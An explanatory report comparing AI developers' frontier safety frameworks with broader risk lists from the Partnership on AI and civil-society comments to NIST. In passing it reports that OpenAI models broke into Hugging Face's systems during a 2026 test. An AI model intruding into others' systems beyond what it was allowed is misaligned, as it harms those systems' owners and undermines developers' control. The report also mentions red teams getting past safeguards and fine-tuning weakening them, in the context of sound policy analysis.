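# Civil-society and multistakeholder risk lists for foundation models, and why frontier safety frameworks rarely adopted them

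## What is a frontier safety framework's risk list, and who tries to shape it?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Each framework is based on a short list of hazards, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2023 other organisations have drawn up much longer lists for the same kind of model that cover discrimination, labour conditions, privacy and environmental damage as well as bioweapons. These organisations include the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profit groups, and the rights, labour, consumer and research groups that respond to governments' requests for comment. Most of the risks they added never appeared in the developers' own lists.

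Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and that people can put to many different uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The same model may draft a company's job advertisements for one user and answer questions about growing bacteria for another, so a list of everything that could go wrong with it could go on indefinitely, and anyone who writes one has to decide where to stop. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models.

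### One hazard, from threat to threshold

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Also in May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, a larger group of developers promised to publish their own frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework.

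A tracked risk is a risk category for which a framework sets tests, and usually thresholds and required responses. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. OpenAI used the word "tracked" in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

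The process is easiest to follow for biological weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI starts from a threat model, a written account of who might do what harm with an AI model's help. In this case, a novice with a basic technical background but no specialist training gets from the model whatever they lacked to make a known pathogen. The expected result is more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. A threat qualifies only if it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

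OpenAI then tests the model with questions that domain experts wrote on the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea through acquiring, multiplying and preparing the material to releasing it. Some questions cover the laboratory troubleshooting on which a beginner would get stuck. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract from it. They treat the score as a minimum, because better techniques may extract more later. Automated tests run before every release that the framework covers. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower and more expensive work, such as studies in a real laboratory.

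OpenAI then judges the test score against two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with every tool available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human when connected to equipment. At High, OpenAI may not release the model until it has built safeguards against misuse and tightened security around the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

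Developers have already acted on the biological hazard. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. Their tests had not shown that the models could help novices build weapons, but the companies acted because the tests could not rule it out.

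OpenAI tracks cyberattack in the same way, and has delayed a model because of it. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Three and a half weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

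It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. Other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that July, and OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident. The 2025 text calls for a halt until Critical safeguards are written, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter rules while it wrote them. Still, the rating delayed the company, and the precautions used computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI was still using the rating in November, when it released a specialised hacking model only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

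Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, much of which dates back to 2023. The duties are somewhat flexible even for tracked risks. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" on the most important points, such as a pause in development.

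### What happens to a hazard that is not on the list

If a risk is not on the list, the framework doesn't require the developer to test for it before release or watch a threshold for it, so no test result for that risk can delay the model.

OpenAI tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category. Its recent models had already reached "medium" on the company's scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the older rule, OpenAI would release no model above medium. One more step up on persuasion would therefore have blocked a model's release, unless safeguards brought the rating back down. After April 2025 the same step had no consequence, and OpenAI stopped running the pre-release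 assessment that could have detected it.

OpenAI still acts against propaganda by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating and shutting down influence operations. Google DeepMind made a similar division of labour explicit from the start by presenting its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* as a complement to Google's existing responsibility practices, which were to handle hazards not on the list. Terms of service bind users after a model is released, whereas a threshold binds the developer before release.

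A framework can also list a hazard without fully tracking it. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a group of "research categories", for which it promises to study the threat and improve its measurements but sets no threshold. Manipulation has since returned with a similar partial status. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, beside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It sets out tiers of rising capability for the other three but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

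Frameworks do worse on hazards that nobody has thought of yet. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve companies near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The study graded what companies had written down, so a developer may do more in practice than its score suggests, but outsiders can hold it only to what it has published.

### Severe risks and societal harms

The short lists and the long ones differ mainly over two categories, severe risks and societal harms. A severe risk, which some developers call a "catastrophic risk", is a risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of control over AI systems. For example, a terrorist group might release a pathogen it made with a model's help. A societal harm is harm to groups, institutions or society, often built up from many small effects. For example, thousands of employers might use one foundation model to sort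 job applications, and the model might mark down applicants from one ethnic group slightly each time. No single rejection would make the news, and many of the people affected would never learn of the bias.

Societal harm is not necessarily smaller. If the sorting model cost 100,000 applicants $20,000 each in lost wages, the total would be $2 billion. OpenAI's document for regulators sets a much lower threshold than the company's own framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the deaths or losses must come from a single incident. Small, separate losses do not meet that test, however large their total.

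Some hazards fit either description, most clearly disinformation. If a hostile state used a model to turn an election or set off mass violence with false reports, the result would be close to a severe event, and it would count as misuse, the use of a model by a person who intends harm. A slow rise in plausible falsehoods from no particular author, which leaves people less sure what to believe, is a societal harm. Developers have classified the problem both ways. OpenAI argued in 2025 that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it, aimed at models that someone could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026)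 still called that threshold exploratory.

Scientists who advise governments have also had to choose which risks to cover, and have narrowed their choice. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues left all four out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, though they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. They referred readers with broader concerns to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

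### Who has a say

Developers write the lists and can change them when they like. OpenAI says it draws on academic researchers, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum (an association of frontier developers) when it decides which risks to track. It does not name rights, labour or consumer groups, although some of the independent experts may come from them.

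Governments long left safety frameworks to the companies, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own policy as voluntary, but regulation is increasing. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. The contents of a framework's risk list matter more once a regulator can enforce them.

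Outsiders usually reach governments through a consultation, a formal invitation to comment on a question or a draft text. Officials publish the text with a deadline, and anyone may send a written answer. The officials must receive the comments but need not act on them. Drafts can also move away from what critics want. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that the latest draft of the EU code no longer required developers to test for disinformation, only to consider doing so.

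Many of those who answer consultations belong to civil society, meaning non-profit groups independent of government and business, and their agendas differ. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival, objected to the clause about rivals and warned of uncontrollable AI. SaferAI, the research group behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, measures frameworks against practice in aviation and nuclear power. It complains that companies handle even the short list badly, with a median score of 18 per cent.

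The last party is the multistakeholder body, in which companies, civil-society groups, academics and sometimes governments draft guidance together. The leading example in this field is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016. Its partners include large technology companies, but it cannot compel them to follow its guidance.

In 2023 the Partnership on AI produced a broad list, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which makes recommendations on bias, pay for data workers and environmental reporting as well as on malicious use. More than 40 institutions took part in the drafting. The named members of the working group include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and researchers from civil-society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Meta's vice-president for AI research, who was also vice-chair of the Partnership's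 board, publicly praised the result. But the Partnership cautions that the text does not represent the views of individual contributors or their employers.

Drafting of the broad list ran through the summer of 2023. Anthropic published its framework that September and OpenAI followed in December, both covering only catastrophic risks. Most developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit kept their lists about as narrow. Several companies whose staff had helped write the broad list therefore used a much shorter one for decisions that can delay a release.

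## What did the Partnership on AI put on its list, and how was the list made?

The Partnership on AI released its broad list, the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in London on 24 October 2023, eight days before the first international AI safety summit opened in Britain. At the launch, the Partnership on AI (2023) described it as guidelines for "voluntary action" by the companies that train foundation models. It maps 16 risks and gives developers 22 guidelines for addressing them at each stage of a model's life.

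### A map of 16 risks

The map is a chart with a short label for each risk. Some labels concern harmful content: hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), toxicity and hate speech, disinformation, and non-consensual imagery. Others concern people who use a model to harm someone else through impersonation or fraud, automated surveillance, automated crime, or instructions for malicious acts. The chart also covers bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, and the danger that users treat a chatbot as a person and rely on it too much. Two labels cover poor robustness and flaws in the data or model that an attacker can exploit. The remaining three concern harms that users rarely see: environmental damage, the effect on jobs, and the treatment of data enrichment workers, who are paid to label training data and check a model's answers.

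Bioweapons and cyberattacks, the risks developers built their frameworks around, appear on the chart only as bracketed examples, under malicious instructions and automated crime. The chart omits loss of human control over AI, though the Partnership cautions that the chart is incomplete and expects it to change.

The Partnership on AI arranged the risks along two axes, one of which runs from model risk to application risk. Model risks come from the foundation model itself, such as bias in its training data. Application risks arise when someone builds a product on the model or uses it, and they include deliberate misuse and damage from wrong or biased outputs. Bias can involve both. If a model that sorts job applications is biased, the skew in its training data is a model risk, which the developer can reduce. The rejection of a qualified applicant is an application risk, which depends partly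 on the firm that built the hiring tool. The Partnership expects such firms to manage much of the application risk themselves, but it wants developers to help by documenting their models' limits and labelling AI-generated media.

The other axis runs from known to speculative. Researchers understand known risks reasonably well from evidence or past experience, while nobody has repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied speculative risks. By these definitions, discrimination was a known risk in 2023, and a biological attack with a chatbot's help was speculative. A risk can move along this axis. Automated cyberattack has been hard to call speculative since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

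Neither axis measures how bad the harm would be, and this is the biggest difference from a frontier safety framework. OpenAI screens risks by severity first, and by its own assessment most of the 16 risks would be excluded at that step. The Partnership did not screen for severity, so hallucination and bioweapons appear on the same chart. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the project, presented this breadth as a strength because it "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". But the chart doesn't help a developer with limited staff and time decide which risk to deal with first.

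The Partnership also sorted the risks into malicious uses, societal risks and "other risks". Fraud fits the definition of a malicious use, and discrimination fits that of a societal risk. A robustness failure, in which a model breaks down on unusual input, fits neither. The guidelines use the same categories. One guideline on internal testing, for example, covers both societal risks and malicious uses, so a developer who follows it tests for bias and for whether the model helps with weapons in the same round and under the same rules.

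### Twenty-two guidelines, scaled to the model

Five of the guidelines cover research and development, six the period before release, and four the period after it. The other seven come under the heading "societal impact" and apply throughout a model's life. For each guideline, the Partnership on AI listed baseline practices as a suggested minimum and usually added recommended practices for developers willing to go further.

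Few of the 16 risks have their own guideline. Data workers' conditions, environmental damage, severe labour-market disruption and security flaws each have one. A guideline on labelling synthetic content applies to disinformation, impersonation and faked images. The Partnership expects developers to handle the rest, including bioweapons, through general duties to test, restrict and monitor. Its instructions are therefore more specific on several societal harms than on the severe risks that companies track.

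The number of guidelines that apply depends on the type of model and how the developer releases it. The Partnership defined three types of model. A specialised model does one narrow job, such as composing music. An advanced model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, can produce convincing text, images, speech or code, or serve many different purposes. A frontier model goes significantly beyond the current state of the art. The only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models", so the guidance named no existing product in its strictest category.

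A developer only had to answer yes to one of four questions to place its model in the Partnership on AI's frontier category. One question was whether the model could carry out commands or act directly in the real world. Many commercial assistants of 2026 can, so they belong in that category. The Partnership tells developers to choose the higher type when a model falls between two, and to go through the guidelines again after any update that greatly expands what the model can do.

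There are four types of release. In an open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work. With restricted access, customers use the model through the company's own interface and never hold a copy. Closed development keeps the model inside the company, apart from limited outside testing. A research release shares an experiment or demonstration that would need a lot more work before anyone could sell it. The number of guidelines for each combination is as follows:

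| Type of model | Open release | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | none (restrict access first) | 22 | 8 | 13 |

Five guidelines apply to every combination that has any guidelines: look for new risks, fix security flaws, set up risk management, test the model internally, and source labour responsibly. So even a company privately experimenting with a music generator should make sure its data workers earn a living wage. Human rights checks apply to only three of the combinations, and the guideline on severe labour-market risk applies to one.

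The Partnership left the cell for open frontier models empty on purpose. It recommended that developers begin with staged releases and restricted access, and consider openness only after they have shown that their safeguards work. Such models might have abilities that nobody has tested in practice, and a developer cannot withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. This advice is the closest the Partnership comes to telling a company not to release something.

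The guidance has few guidelines for closed development because it is based on the idea that risk grows with access, and this part of it has aged badly. The eight guidelines for a closed frontier model leave out external evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting. They would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if the model responsible had been used only inside the company.

### One frontier model through all 22

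All 22 guidelines apply in only one case, a frontier model with restricted access. An example is a company that sets out to train a general-purpose model well ahead of its rivals and plans to sell access to it online. In November 2024 the Partnership published a checklist for this case, also titled *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*.

Before training, the company forecasts the model's capabilities. It also writes a "pre-systems card" describing its plans for training data, testing and safety work, and submits the card to regulators where the law requires it. As a recommended extra, it can write a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop, and show the card to independent experts. It then starts with smaller versions of the model, tests them, fixes the problems it finds and revises the forecast as it scales up. Meanwhile, it secures the model against leaks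 and tampering and sets up oversight, such as an independent safety board, to decide how to release models and when to hold them back.

Before release, teams that include social scientists, ethics specialists and security staff test the model for fairness, harmful output and foreseeable misuse. Outside researchers get enough access, computing power and time to run their own tests, and independent parties audit the model. The company also commissions red teams, made up of experts and people the model may affect, to attack the model and find its flaws. It publishes a "key ingredient list", which can cover the computing power, size, design and training data behind the model, unless publication would be dangerous. It reports its test results and the gaps in them, and gives customers documentation for building on the model safely. It limits misuse with identity checks, caps on the number of requests,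 and content filters.

After release, the company monitors the model for bias, misuse and risks that appear when someone combines it with other models. It gives outsiders a way to report safety incidents, tells regulators about critical ones, and sets criteria in advance for restricting, suspending or retiring the model.

A company worried only about severe risks might do most of this anyway, but the societal-impact guidelines go further. Three cover outside inspection of models and training data, channels for feedback, and the labelling of synthetic content. The other four relate most directly to the harms that safety frameworks leave out.

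On human rights, the baseline is to "establish processes for conducting human rights impact assessments pre-deployment". The company should follow the United Nations' guiding principles for business and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022. It should also address possible effects on vulnerable communities. Publishing the risks it finds is only a recommended practice.

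The company should measure energy use and carbon emissions, and "monitor and report on environmental impacts" of both building and running the model. It can meet this baseline however high the figures are. Considering them in decisions about the model is recommended but not required.

The guideline on data workers is the most concrete of the 22. The company must pay them "above the workers' local living wage", or hire only contractors who do. The workers should get instructions that have been tested for clarity, the right to opt out of tasks, and a simple way to report problems. An outsider with access to the payslips could check whether a company had complied on pay, but outsiders could not check compliance with most of the other guidelines.

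The guideline on severe labour-market risk is structured most like a tracked risk. The company assesses the model's likely effect on jobs and, after consulting experts and affected communities, sets thresholds for when the risk is "sufficiently severe to warrant disclosure". It reviews these thresholds regularly. But the company chooses the thresholds itself, and crossing one leads only to disclosure, so it could still release a model that it expected to cause severe job losses once it had published its assessment.

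### Who wrote it

The Partnership's Safety-Critical AI Steering Committee, a group of members and outside experts, began discussing the project in 2022. Formal work started in April 2023 at a workshop the Partnership ran with IBM. Srikumar's team then developed the text in meetings with a working group.

The Partnership on AI named 15 people in the working group. Eight of them worked for companies, including Apple and IBM as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers. Five came from research institutes and non-profits, namely the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society. The other two worked for the Partnership. Jerremy Holland, the member from Apple, also chaired the Partnership's board.

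No one in the group came from a trade union, an environmental organisation or a body that represents data workers, although the guidance touches on the concerns of all three. Such groups may have been among the 40 or more institutions that contributed, which the Partnership did not list in full. Company staff helped write the guidance, which includes a living wage for data workers and public reporting on emissions, whatever their employers later did about either.

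Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union sat on the steering committee. She called the guidance a critical contribution and particularly valued its coverage of models that have no specific use yet and so may not clearly fall under existing rules. She also said "we urgently need updated regulation" of the harms that automated systems had already caused. The Partnership agreed that its guidance should not replace regulation.

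The Partnership's guidance carries a disclaimer, common in documents of this kind, that the text does not represent the views of contributors or their employers. So although an OpenAI employee helped draft the guidance, OpenAI broke no commitment when it published its own, much narrower framework.

### What the guidance leaves to developers

Almost nothing in the guidance could hold up a release the way OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons can. The Partnership set no level of bias, emissions or dangerous capability at which a developer must stop. It asks developers to decide when a model should not be released, but it suggests no conditions. It says they should "adapt deployment plans accordingly" after testing, but it does not specify which results call for which changes.

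The guidance also has supporters but no signatories, so no company has promised to follow it, and nobody checks whether companies do. In 2023 the Partnership did plan something close to a check, a group that would publish yearly examples of how developers applied the guidance. It described robust third-party auditing as an open problem that needed more research.

The Partnership meant its guidelines to be general, calling them a starting point that it expected others to turn into specific tools. This was partly reasonable, because in 2023 nobody had an agreed way to measure in advance how a model would affect employment, and any fixed limit would have been hard to defend. But tests for biological risk were also immature, and OpenAI published thresholds for it less than two months after the guidelines came out. A company writing its own rules can set a provisional threshold and change it later,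 while forty institutions with different interests would first have had to agree on one.

### After the comment period

The Partnership took public comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish an updated version of the guidance that spring, but no full revision seems to have appeared. In August 2026 the project's web page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, listed six items, the latest from 26 November 2024. None was a full revision or a set of yearly examples from developers.

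The Partnership then turned to open models and who is responsible for them. Commenters had urged it to look beyond developers, because other firms adapt, host and build on a model once its weights are public. In April 2024 the Partnership held a workshop on safeguards with the software-sharing platform GitHub. Fifty experts attended, according to the Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, and an official from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency then consulting on open models, gave the opening remarks. The Partnership also submitted a comment to that consultation, *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that safeguards should be proportionate to risk and calling voluntary frameworks "part of the solution".

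In July 2024 it followed with a longer report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024). "Value chain" here means all the organisations that bring an AI system to market and maintain it, a usage the Partnership took from the EU's AI Act.

The results informed three checklists in November 2024, the closest thing to the promised update. The checklist for frontier models with restricted access has the same 22 guidelines as the 2023 version. The main change is that the definition of a frontier model now mentions "agentic AI", meaning systems that act on a user's behalf. The checklist for closed frontier models, published under the same title, still has eight guidelines and still omits incident reporting.

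The Partnership changed its advice on open models far more. For advanced open models, its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* assigns each safeguard to a main actor and often a second one. The developer filters child sexual abuse material out of the training data, and firms that adapt the model share the task. Hosting services, such as Hugging Face, moderate the models on their sites. Firms that adapt the model or build applications add content filters suited to their own users.

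The Partnership openly acknowledges the limits of these measures. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce once copies of the model circulate, and it may drive users to models with fewer restrictions. Users can avoid a watermark on AI-written text by running an open model without the watermarking step. Such admissions are useful, but the 2023 guidelines mostly tell developers what to do and contain few of them.

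By then the Partnership also hoped that the checklists would inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a post that month, *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, it presented its guidance as something the EU could learn from.

Two Partnership researchers, Pratt and Tanjaya, then studied what developers disclose once their models are in use, which several of the 22 guidelines cover. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), they identified four useful practices from working-group discussions and a workshop: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They then reviewed how widely companies had adopted these practices. Because the practices overlap with the guidelines, the review is the best evidence the Partnership has published on whether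 developers do what it recommends, though it was not an audit of compliance.

Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it. Few companies reported how people used their models; Anthropic's reports were an early exception. Companies that control access to their models watched for abuse, but there was little sign that they released summaries of what they found. Most had forms or email addresses for complaints but seldom disclosed what happened to the complaints. Universities, civil-society groups and other watchdogs led research on jobs and the environment, the two subjects on which the Partnership had asked companies to publish their own assessments.

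According to the report, the lack of disclosure is partly due to practical obstacles. Companies have no shared template for this kind of disclosure, and nobody has agreed who should collect the data, so each organisation can say the job belongs to another. The developer of a model may never see how customers' applications behave, and privacy rules or competition may prevent the firms that run those applications from sharing the data. For open models, much of the information is scattered among users whom the developer cannot identify.

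Companies also have their own reasons to avoid disclosure, which can expose trade secrets, attract lawsuits or worry investors. Shared standards would do little about that. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that policymakers look at where rules are needed, and they see a role for governments in requiring documentation where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests.

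## What did civil-society groups tell US agencies, and did the texts change?

The Partnership on AI wrote its list for companies, which were free to ignore it. Other groups took their case to government, and in the United States they mostly addressed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Its AI guidance is voluntary too, but President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had given it much of the federal work on AI, and it housed the new US AI Safety Institute. NIST often publishes a draft, takes comments and publishes a revised text, so anyone can check which requests appear in the final wording. It is harder to establish whether a request caused a change, because dozens of organisations often asked for similar things.

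### The letter to the Commerce Secretary

On 18 March 2024, 21 organisations sent Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, a letter titled *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future*. The first two signatories were Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group that later criticised OpenAI for dropping persuasion. The American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, Mozilla, Public Citizen, the AI Now Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists also signed. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Communications Workers of America gave organised labour a voice it had lacked in the Partnership's working group.

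Data & Society presented the letter, which was not a reply to a consultation, as a response to some people in industry and government focusing on AI's more speculative "existential" risks. The executive order had told NIST to look at new dangers from advanced models, and NIST was bringing in specialists in those dangers while it faced budget cuts. The signatories wanted NIST to keep a broad view of AI safety that included "the entire range of algorithmic harms", and the Safety Institute to cover ordinary automated decision systems, such as those that decide on benefits, as well as the most advanced models.

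They first argued that the evidence for existential risk was "in many ways speculative", and cited a letter from the House science committee that had criticised research in the area as self-referential. By contrast, they could point to studies and news reports of biased medical answers, seniors losing care after an algorithm's decision, false arrests after facial recognition, and heavy use of water and energy. This evidence is a good reason not to neglect those harms. But an argument from past harm will always give less weight to harms that have not happened yet, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help.

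The second argument was that testing before release, assessing impact, measuring continuously and repairing harm are useful against both discrimination and dangers such as an AI system that hijacks critical infrastructure, so an agency that learns to do these things on present harms will be better prepared for new ones. This argument holds better for general procedure than for the tests themselves, since a test for bias in hiring reveals little about pathogens. CDT and Data & Society conceded part of this six months later, when they wrote that different risks need different techniques "to an extent".

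The signatories asked NIST to staff and fund the rest of its work, not to drop the severe risks. In May 2024 NIST launched ARIA, a programme that tests AI in its social setting, roughly as the letter recommended. However, NIST lists ARIA under a task that the executive order had set the previous October, so there is no way to show that the letter contributed. The Safety Institute's own draft guidance, published that July, left out most of what the signatories had asked the institute to cover.

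### The misuse guidance and its critics

That draft was NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). In the executive order, "dual-use foundation model" means a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The institute asked for comments by 9 September.

The draft was close to a government template for a frontier safety framework. A developer would write threat profiles, each naming an attacker, a capability and a harmful task, and decide what level of risk was unacceptable for each. It would then test the model and have independent experts try to get past its safeguards. It would release the model only if the risk stayed within the limits it had set. The threats were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children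 or of adults who had not consented. NIST noted that the draft did not address "other important risks from foundation models, such as bias, discrimination, and hallucination", and referred developers to its other guidance for those.

CDT and Data & Society submitted a joint 16-page response with six main requests. The first was to add bias, discrimination and hallucination to the guidance. They warned that leaving these out would be "a significant failure" and would suggest to developers that misuse matters less when it mainly harms marginalised groups.

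They gave two reasons. One was that people can misuse a model to discriminate. In one experiment, researchers manipulated how a model chose its words and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. Russia's use of social media to inflame divisions before the 2016 US election showed that states have similar aims. The argument was clever because it used NIST's own definition of misuse. But it would bring only deliberate discrimination into the guidance. Unintended bias, as in the sorting of job applications, would still be left out, and most of the March letter was about that kind of harm.

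The other reason was that the harms already on NIST's list affect some groups more than others. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. Automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people, and tools for detecting abusive images would fail some of the people who most need them if they had the same flaw. On this view, a developer cannot handle even the short list properly without studying bias. The argument is convincing for sexual images and scams, where the victims differ by sex or age. It is weaker for a pathogen, although CDT and Data & Society suggested consulting epidemiologists about how such a threat might spread.

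Several of their other requests would have improved tests for severe risks whatever the scope. They wanted social scientists, public health experts and affected communities involved from planning to monitoring. A red team of only specialists in complex cyberattacks might overlook phishing, and one of only virologists might overlook disinformation about a new outbreak. They also wanted red teams to know the common tricks for getting past safeguards, and to test a model with the same tools and filters its users would have.

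CDT and Data & Society were also concerned about how much can be learned from a test score. A developer might measure manipulation by how readily a model flatters users, which is a reasonable proxy for a political chatbot but nearly irrelevant for an app that sets reminders. Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own data, can also weaken safeguards even when the data are harmless. The two groups therefore asked NIST to advise developers on how to warn customers that test results and safeguards might not hold once a model is adapted.

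Finally, the commenters asked for openness about how developers decide what risk is tolerable. They pointed out that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no detailed account of how to weigh risks, benefits and costs. They also feared that developers might read the draft as forbidding release whenever a risk could not be fixed inside the model, and they wanted room to release models, especially open ones, whose benefits clearly outweighed such risks.

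The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, made a similar case for privacy in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). A model can retain personal details from its training data, and attackers can expose them. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. Adding random noise during training gives some protection, but no single place to add it stops every attack without making the model less accurate. EPIC asked NIST to add privacy to all seven objectives of the guidance, for instance by having red teams look for leaks of personal data. It also argued that bias is a security problem, since an attacker could disrupt markets by planting a bias in a model that banks use.

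Non-profits differed on what else the guidance should cover. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger of AI systems escaping human control, accepted the focus on misuse but wanted later guidance to cover accidents and misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) welcomed the draft as a significant step against catastrophic risks.

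### What changed in the second draft

The institute published NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. The table compares the two drafts on the main points the three groups raised.

| Request | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover bias, discrimination and hallucination (CDT and Data & Society; EPIC on bias) | NIST named all three as outside the scope | Still outside, but NIST no longer named them |
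| Put subject experts and varied perspectives on red teams (CDT and Data & Society) | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Consider expertise, independence and diversity of perspectives when choosing a team |
| Record how the developer weighs risks and benefits (CDT and Data & Society) | Record the resulting thresholds | Record the procedure and criteria for choosing safeguards |
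| Admit that safeguards themselves are undeveloped (CDT and Data & Society) | Only the methods for testing them are "nascent" | Safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle" |
| Use qualitative judgement as well as scores (CDT and Data & Society) | No general advice to do so | Consider both when assessing risk |
| Help the firms that build on a model (CDT and Data & Society) | Brief mention | New section on eight kinds of organisation and user |
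| Add privacy throughout (EPIC) | Monitor for misuse "while maintaining privacy of users" | Same wording; none of EPIC's specific additions |

The groups had the most success on method. The closest match is the line about brittle safeguards, a problem that CDT and Data & Society had complained the first draft overlooked. But many researchers had been publishing the same finding, and NIST cited that research.

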